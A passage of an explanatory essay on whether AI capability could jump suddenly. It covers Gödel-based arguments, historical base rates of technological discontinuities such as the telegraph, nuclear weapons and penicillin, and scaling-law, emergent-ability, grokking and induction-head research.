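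Penrose's version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes from the encyclopedia, runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures everything a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician knows that her own reasoning is sound. So *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* plus the assumption that she is *F*.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
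4. But *F*′ can't prove that sentence, so *F* doesn't capture her reasoning after all.

The usual answer is that step 2 is false, because people, including mathematicians, make mistakes and can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Without that certainty, the mathematician knows only that *if* her reasoning is consistent, the Gödel sentence is true, and a formal system can prove that much about itself. People also have blind spots of the same kind. A standard example is "Penrose will never consistently believe this sentence", which everyone except Penrose can see is true. The logician Stanisław Krajewski reviews the argument's history in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (2020) and agrees with Gödel that the theorem alone does not show that minds aren't machines.

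Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use similar ideas to prove a narrower claim, that no AI can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They call an AI accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if its users assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every instance of a task that people can provably solve.

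One of their proofs concerns an AI that judges whether programs always stop. They construct a special program whose input is another program *P* and a record of the AI judging *P*. If the record is genuine and the AI concluded that *P* always stops, the special program runs *P* on that same input and returns a different output from *P*'s. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI is accurate, the special program always stops, because it only runs programs that do. But the AI can never conclude this. If it did, someone could give the special program its own code and the record of that judgment, and its output would have to differ from itself. People who trust the AI to be accurate can therefore prove that the special program always stops, but the AI can't.

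This definition of human-level reasoning is very strict. An AI that outdoes people at everything else would not meet it if it failed on a single peculiar program. The theorem also does not rule out an AI that matches people at every task and, like them, is sometimes wrong.

AI systems do original mathematics. One disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a result that the blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls impressive. This doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, whose argument was about Gödel sentences, but it makes it hard to say what practical limit their argument would impose.

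### Complexity as a ceiling

Some writers make the weaker claim that AI may reach human level but can't get far beyond it, because important problems become so much harder as they grow. The technologist Ramez Naam illustrated this with a calculation that assumes the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence.

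The writer Gwern Branwen, who quotes this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could reach 100 percent just by copying itself. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI can use more machines as improvement gets harder. The growth models covered later address the separate question of how fast research gets harder.

In Branwen's reconstruction, the general argument is that most tasks that need intelligence are intractable, so the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, which have little effect in the long run. The conclusion depends on every step, and Branwen thinks each one is doubtful or false.

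The first link fails partly because theorems about hard problems usually describe the worst case. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about *n*^2 steps on some lists of *n* items, while a rival method never needs more than about *n* log *n*. Programmers often prefer Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster. The theorems also tend to be about exact solutions, and approximate ones are often good enough.

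The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits *n* cities and returns home. It is NP-hard, and there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes, which is 181,440 for 10 cities and about 7 × 10^79 for 60. But a computer can quickly find a route at most twice as long as the shortest one. It first finds the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities. Their total length can't exceed that of the best route, because removing one leg from the best route leaves roads that still connect every city. Travelling each road once in each direction therefore visits every city and covers at most twice the length of the best route. Skipping cities already visited and going straight to the next new one can only shorten the trip.

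In practice, programs do far better than this guarantee. They have found the shortest possible tour for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible, which is less than five extra kilometres in every 10,000.

The difference between exact and approximate solutions also matters for an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a mind must solve the "frame problem" of working out which facts are relevant to a situation. The frame problem is close to Dreyfus's regress of contexts and is intractable in general. Guerzhoy reads Fodor's argument as showing only that human-level language may be intractable, because it does not include the claim that people always solve the frame problem exactly. However, van Rooij and colleagues' theorem already covers programs that barely beat guessing,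 so approximation alone does not answer it. The reply to the theorem is that human behaviour need not be a worst case.

Complexity theory can still help us judge how hard a problem is. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Complexity No Bar to AI*, called it a decent guide, especially to how hard typical cases are to approximate. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in this way, and a nearly correct key is useless to a thief. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), from the same blog that discussed Erdős's conjecture, uses the name "Optiland" for the present situation, in which AI and other advances provide most of the benefits of solving hard problems quickly while codes remain unbreakable. A far more intelligent AI might not break them either. But Branwen points out that spies rarely need to, since they can steal keys, tamper with computers during delivery or exploit faulty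 software.

Branwen's last main reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict the score between any two of them. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016, was rated 3358. The program's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If there are no draws, it wins 94 percent of single games but 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Chess suits this argument unusually well because both players see the whole board and luck plays little part. In business or war, the same edge would take longer to show but could still add up over thousands of decisions.

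Branwen also uses animal brains as an example. A house mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times as clever. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. The difference was still enough for people to reach the moon and drive many other species to extinction.

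## How often other technologies have jumped

None of the mathematical arguments shows that human-level AI is impossible or settles whether it will arrive smoothly. Counting how often other technologies have jumped would give a base rate, the chance of a jump to assume before considering anything special about AI.

### AI Impacts' search

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, some from readers who hoped for a reward, and some from an image search for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for measures that people care about and that had usable historical data. The finished cases cover 38 trends in 21 areas, but the researchers had not finished with about fifty of the suggestions.

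To measure each jump, the researchers had to judge the earlier trend. They treated trends as linear or exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and leaned towards exponential when unsure. When progress suddenly sped up, they waited for two jumps in a row before treating the faster pace as normal, so one change of pace could count as two discontinuities.

AI Impacts found 63 events that each put some trend at least ten years ahead. In 48 of them, the earlier trend was too noisy or sparse for the departure from it to be remarkable. Another five were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other ten, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes, were clear jumps of more than a century.

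| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
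| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

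### The telegraph and penicillin

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest ships took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. The first cable, which failed after about six weeks, took 16 hours to send 98 words, or about six words an hour. At that rate 140 characters, or about 25 words, took about four hours. A message of 1,400 words would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a fast ship, so the cable was no faster than a ship for longer messages.

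A rough calculation shows how this becomes two thousand years. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots. A ship that covers 3,000 nautical miles in nine and a half days averages about 13. If speed grew exponentially over the 365 years between them, its growth rate was

ln(13 / 5.8) / 365 ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percent a year.

The cable carried a 25-word message 1,400/25 = 56 times as fast as a ship. At the old rate, that gain would have taken

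ln(56) / 0.0022 ≈ 1,800 years.

AI Impacts' own data and choice of trend give 2,085. Much of the size of this jump comes from how slowly ships had improved.

The choice of measure matters just as much. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies how much information a system can carry by how far it can carry it, and finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both telegraph cables. AI Impacts later found errors in the study that it had not yet corrected, but it did not expect the corrections to change the result.

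Penicillin is a famous invention that produced no jump. Doctors first treated a patient with it in 1941, and American companies began mass production over the next three years. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* examines deaths from syphilis in the United States between 1916 and 2015. The biggest departure from the trend, around 1940, was a fall equal to five years of progress. Penicillin can't have caused it, because in June 1942 the American supply was still only enough for ten patients. Deaths continued to fall rapidly, but never by ten years' worth of progress at once.

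Slow distribution could hide a sudden improvement in the drug itself, so the researchers also compared treatments. The older combination of arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, and early penicillin did not clearly do better. But the older treatment was toxic and took about a year, compared with about eight days for penicillin, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. If there was a jump, it was probably in the total burden of treatment, including the suffering, for which nobody has good figures. That burden was already falling steeply before penicillin, because in 1910 the arsenic drug Salvarsan had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have helped the rest.

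### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten events were speed records for crossing the Atlantic, which a technology can set only once it has the range to cross. The Wrights' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes did not fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as liners. Gradual progress in speed and range therefore produced a 351-year jump in crossing speed.

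The missile is an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. That was far above the record for aeroplanes, so the first missile with enough range was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this. The argument from AI's uneven skills relies on the same kind of threshold.

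Two of the jumps followed discoveries in basic physics. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold over a thousand years before nuclear fission gave access to a much denser source of energy. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous expense, and the United States spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars. The accepted theory of superconductors had seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the 1987 material worked above 90. However, many other 20th-century breakthroughs in physics produced no jump on the list.

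Some other jumps happened because somebody wanted something unusual. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. The German army wanted it for frightening Parisians. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

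This pattern somewhat supports Christiano's view that jumps occur where few people were trying. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's overall performance from measures of a single feature, such as a ship's size. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less clear ones, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* reports that ocean liners competed for a well-known speed title, and that their records from 1841 to 1909 include only one jump, of ten years. Jumps were larger and more frequent in the age of flight, when the crossing record seems to have mattered less. AI Impacts regards this as weak evidence. Nuclear weapons count against a strict version of the rule, since armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries.

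Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

### Sempere's count

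Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat this share as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, including those in aviation, printing and radar.

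Twelve in 50 is 24 percent, but that count is based on one person's impressions rather than measurements. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' tests, which leaves 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent. Leaving out printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. That suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and about 0.1 percent a year for one chosen at random. The rate of jumps in AI Impacts' trends also averaged 0.1 percent a year. The agreement may be a coincidence, since AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps, which raises its rate, but followed some of them through many centuries without jumps, which lowers it.

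A member of AI Impacts replied that Sempere had done something like the first stage of their own work, picking out promising candidates. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the twelve technologies that Sempere thought had probably made big jumps, and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would be confirmed, which is again 10 percent of the 50.

Another objection in the reply was that some categories are much broader than others. Robotics contains many technologies, while condoms are a single product. Even if jumps are rare, a broad field will probably have one somewhere. Sempere sorted the data again and found big jumps in 24 percent of the broad categories and 24 percent of the narrow ones, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones. The sample is too small for this to settle much. AI is clearly a broad field, so a jump in diagnosing cancer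 would count as a jump in AI even though it wouldn't bring a takeoff much closer.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large and robust jump from 10 to about 30 percent, without claiming a principled method. One reason was that GPT-3 might have been a jump, since it had ten times as many weights as the largest language model of four months earlier. Other participants answered that OpenAI had built it to test whether an existing scaling law would continue to hold, which it did. They argued that any jump was in spending rather than in technology.

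### Small steps in electronics

M'Hamdi and Jeong (*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, 2026) used far more data than the other studies. They analysed 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components and looked closely at 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the level that only the best 1 percent of new products reached, and they treated the highest such level to date as the record. They counted a year as an advance if the record improved by a factor of more than about 1.26.

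M'Hamdi and Jeong counted advances in consecutive years as one episode, and 49 of the 63 episodes lasted a single year. They also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first observation accounted for 79.3 percent of the window's gain, measured in logarithms.

These advances are much smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' list. A measure that doubles every three years improves 1.26-fold a year, so an advance of the minimum size is just a normal year's progress for it. M'Hamdi and Jeong's way of measuring progress can also create steps. One unusually good year sets a record that later years may not beat, even if typical products continue to improve. If a year's data are missing, the gains of several years appear together.

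A simple model also produces similar figures. Suppose that each year a capability has a one-in-five chance of improving by a fixed step, whatever happened the year before, and otherwise stays the same. Then 80 percent of episodes last one year. In a three-year window that begins with a step, the chances of zero, one and two further steps are 64, 32 and 4 percent. The first step's average share of the gain is therefore

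0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 1/2 + 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.81.

So the results fit steps that arrive at random, and are only weak evidence for a pattern of long calm followed by a burst. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not yet compared their data with models of smooth progress and of rare random events.

They also tried to forecast advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities, first from the history of each record alone and then with 20 added facts about the products and manufacturers in the market. The extra information made the forecasts worse. Unlike the jump in missile speed, these small steps came with little warning, at least in the catalogue data.

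### A base rate for AI

*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) gives almost the opposite impression from M'Hamdi and Jeong. It cites studies in which the performance of whole fields of technology improved exponentially over the long run, and concludes that nobody has demonstrated a statistically reliable discontinuity. Both findings can be true, because a component might improve by 30 percent in one year and not at all in the next two, yet stay close to an exponential curve for decades. Sparse data can also exaggerate a jump. AI Impacts has one data point for book production every 50 or 100 years, so an ordinary fluctuation can look like a century of progress, and its researchers did not count any of those jumps as robust.

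Even within AI Impacts' data, the base rate depends on whether jumps are measured by how often they occur or by their share of progress. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of an average trend, but they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress. For example, if a measure rises by 1 unit a year for 600 years and then by 100 units the next year, the jump happens in one year out of 601 but accounts for a seventh of the total rise. The share of progress is the better guide to the chance that AI reaches human level during a jump. However, 14 percent is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump.

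AI Impacts had earlier called the base rate of jumps "extremely low". By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than that, though still not very common. The investigation included two AI trends, chess ratings and image labelling, and found no ten-year jump in either. The image data covered only the two years before the important advance, so they are weak evidence.

There are also reasons to adjust the rate downward for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites AI Impacts' work and argues that large jumps are rare in fields that many people are working hard to improve. If progress requires solutions to several problems at once, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel out. With 100 independent contributions of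 equal size, the total varies, relative to its average, only a tenth as much as a single contribution does. This reasoning assumes that AI consists of many separate problems, which Yudkowsky denies.

A more basic difficulty is that AI progresses much faster than the technologies in these studies. One participant in the discussion of Sempere's post imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The compute used in AI was growing so quickly that this 10,000-fold jump in spending equalled slightly less than four years of progress. Effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, has more recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require a 20-billion-fold gain, and a hundred-year jump would require a gain of about 10^103.

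For a measure like that, we can learn almost nothing from how often technologies have jumped ahead by a century's worth of progress. A jump of two years' worth of progress in effective compute would be a gain of more than 100-fold. It could leave developers with a system very unlike any they had tested, but it would be far too small for AI Impacts to count.

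## Training experiments: smooth curves and sudden abilities

Other technologies provide little evidence about jumps this small, but researchers can look for them directly by training many language models that differ in only one respect, such as size or training text, and recording when each ability appears. In these experiments, average loss usually falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear abruptly.

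### The scaling law

The simplest scaling law is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the loss and *C* the training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because nobody can fully predict what people write next. *A* sets the size of the rest of the loss, and *α* sets how fast it shrinks.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues set *E* to 1.9 and find an *α* of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^(−0.093), or about 0.81, so halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which used different text and split it into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, halving the reducible part takes about 90 times as much compute. The exponent therefore depends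 on the text and the training method.

The Chinchilla researchers also separated the two things that compute pays for:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6*ND* FLOP. The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and the third is the loss from having too little text, each with its own constants. If developers enlarge only the network, the third term does not shrink. The study concluded that *N* and *D* should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about ten times as many weights and ten times as much text.

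### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one example, an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Accuracy on the test began to rise suddenly once training compute passed 10^22 FLOP. Many people took such cases as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do.

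Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring might cause the jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that accuracy on these tasks jumps while the probability the model gives to the right tokens rises smoothly.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of success is then *p*^20. The table also shows how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to 50 percent.

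| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 steps right | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its share of perfect answers rises from 12 to 82 percent.

The last column comes from a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use to relate accuracy to task length. The number of steps a model completes at success rate *s* is

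*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles *H*. If models keep halving their error rate, time horizons can keep doubling without a break in the underlying trend.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. Its accuracy per step dropped as the task went on.

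One reason was that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers inserted more errors into the conversation history, accuracy on the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. This looks more like a real jump, since it came from a change in method rather than the scoring.

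The 2023 reply shows that someone who measured the steps could have predicted many of the jumps, but the jumps may still have been important. A program that is 95 percent correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a smooth curve helps only people who know beforehand which part of it is dangerous.

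### Which jumps survive better measurement

Later work found that smooth scores don't make every ability predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, one question at a time. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was closely correlated with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers, the percentage of questions with a close correlation fell to 40.

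To forecast whether a model will choose the right answer, a researcher also needs to forecast the probability it will give each wrong answer. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and one wrong answer 0.05, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, yet it chooses the wrong one. The Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, did not restore the correlation.

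In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As pretraining loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On other tasks, scores improved suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, reversed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

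Forecasts work better when researchers try to predict less. The DataDecide experiments used small models to predict which collection of training text would produce the better large model. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), continuous scores made several well-known benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. But a developer who knows which text is better still can't tell from that when a new ability will appear.

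Some jumps are real, and chance partly determines when they happen. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, which set each network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trained only one network of each size might have seen a leap or a steady climb, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The distribution itself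 also changed abruptly once, when highly successful networks first appeared at three layers.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model with 500 million weights. They randomised its last layer and retrained it 80 times on news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. When the questions made up 10 percent of the text, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least as well as guessing. Every copy of a model three times larger scored about as well as guessing or better. Much of the difference came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, so the jump was real but not very impressive.

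*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests on which a model switches back and forth between kinds of behaviour during pretraining, even when researchers score its probabilities. The model's results on ten common datasets stay stable while this happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some but not all reported jumps.

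People can also cause a jump by using a model differently. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. The report adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

### Abrupt changes inside small networks

In some small networks, researchers can see what changes when an ability appears. One well-studied case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a steep rise in accuracy on new examples long after accuracy on the training examples reaches 100 percent.

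A typical task is addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) divides training into three phases. First the network memorises the answers to the training pairs. Then it gradually builds a general method, which treats the numbers as positions on a circle. Finally it discards what it memorised, and its score on new pairs rises sharply. The network therefore makes most of its progress before the score jumps.

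Grokking depends heavily on training conditions. Networks that saw at least 60 percent of the pairs learned the rule straight away, while those that saw only 10 or 20 percent had not learned it after 40,000 passes through the examples. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), researchers almost eliminated the sharp transition by first training a weaker network and giving its representations of the numbers to a stronger one. *Grokking modular arithmetic* cites an argument that grokking should not happen when a network has unlimited new examples. Pretraining a language model on trillions of tokens is closer to that condition, so grokking is weak evidence about large models.

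Induction heads are more relevant because they form during ordinary pretraining. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. An induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and predicts that the token that came next there will come next again. If a story has already mentioned Harry Potter, the head predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form in a short burst, which does not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. The model then predicts repeated sequences better, but does worse when a token that appeared earlier is followed by a different one.

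*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in attention cause such jumps. It used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Every model at the two largest sizes acquired it, but some smaller ones never did.

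The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the model saved just after a jump into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The model's probability for the right token had also risen sharply, so the scoring did not create the jump. The saved versions were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1 percent of training.

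An abrupt change can still be predictable. Before induction heads form, a network develops heads that attend to the previous token. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) trained 30 small Transformers that differed only in their random seeds and used these earlier heads to predict when induction would appear. The median warning came 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15 percent of training. The best rule based on the loss curve gave only 50 steps' warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened. The rule based on earlier heads also worked on a wider network and on a different artificial language.

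But Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn induction. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms. As with Fermi's reactor, the forecast depended on knowing the mechanism, and nobody has a list of the mechanisms behind the abilities that matter most in large models.

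### How small jumps make a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve could consist entirely of small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently used chunks first. If the *k*-th chunk is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+*α*)), then after the network has learned *n* of them, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to

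*n*^(−*α*).

This is a power law, like the one in the scaling formula.

If *α* = 1, which is much larger than the real exponents but easy to calculate with, about 6 percent of the reducible loss is left after 10 chunks and about 0.6 percent after 100. Learning the 101st chunk removes only 0.006 percent of the original amount, too little to see on a graph, but on a test that needs only that chunk, the score goes from complete failure to complete success. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that the frequencies of skills in real language models roughly fit the theory.

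In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden jumps hidden under a smooth loss curve. They split the loss by individual example and by the direction in which the weights were moving, and grouped examples that improved at the same time. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting the loss by example alone showed when the network learned each digit position. Splitting it by direction as well also showed when the network learned to carry. The method found similar breakthroughs in a model trained on English text.

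If large models work this way, an ability that draws on thousands of chunks will improve smoothly, as Christiano expects, and one that depends on a single missing chunk will appear suddenly. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires a chunk that unlocks a great many others. Induction heads are a mild example because they help with almost any text that repeats itself. But in Michaud and colleagues' model, each chunk's benefit is separate, so the model can't show whether a much more powerful chunk exists.

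### Where efficiency gains come from

A scaling law describes how a model improves with more compute when the training method and data stay fixed. Researchers also improve the method and data, and they have tried to measure how much each improvement reduces the compute needed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a newer open model. The earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest came from much larger and more carefully filtered collections.

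With 10^19 FLOP of compute, better data produced a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better models produced a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The comparison starts after the invention of the Transformer, which partly explains why the gain from better models was small.

Gundlach and colleagues had used a much lower estimate for data, at most threefold, and left it out of their total because it was so uncertain. The two studies measured different things. Patel and Han scored models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Filtering that favours educational text may improve scores on such questions more than it improves text prediction in general.

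Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to the models themselves by running ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Most of the changes they tested gave less than a twofold saving. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

The larger gains depended on scale. An early version of the paper put the total at more than 20,000-fold at about 10^23 FLOP. The revised version estimates 3,360-fold by 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP:

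352 (LSTM to early Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of weights and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 percent of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

A large step in design can still look like steady progress. A series of ever larger Transformers of the same type seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The same series shows no yearly improvement when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising smoothly for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

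The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, an online discussion, cites a 15-fold reduction in training time from 21 separate innovations, an average saving of only about 12 percent each. The innovations affected almost every part of the model. Over a longer period, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a reduction of about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. There was little progress between January and August 2025, then regular improvements from September. Much of the progress in 2024 came from catching up with methods that leading developers already used.

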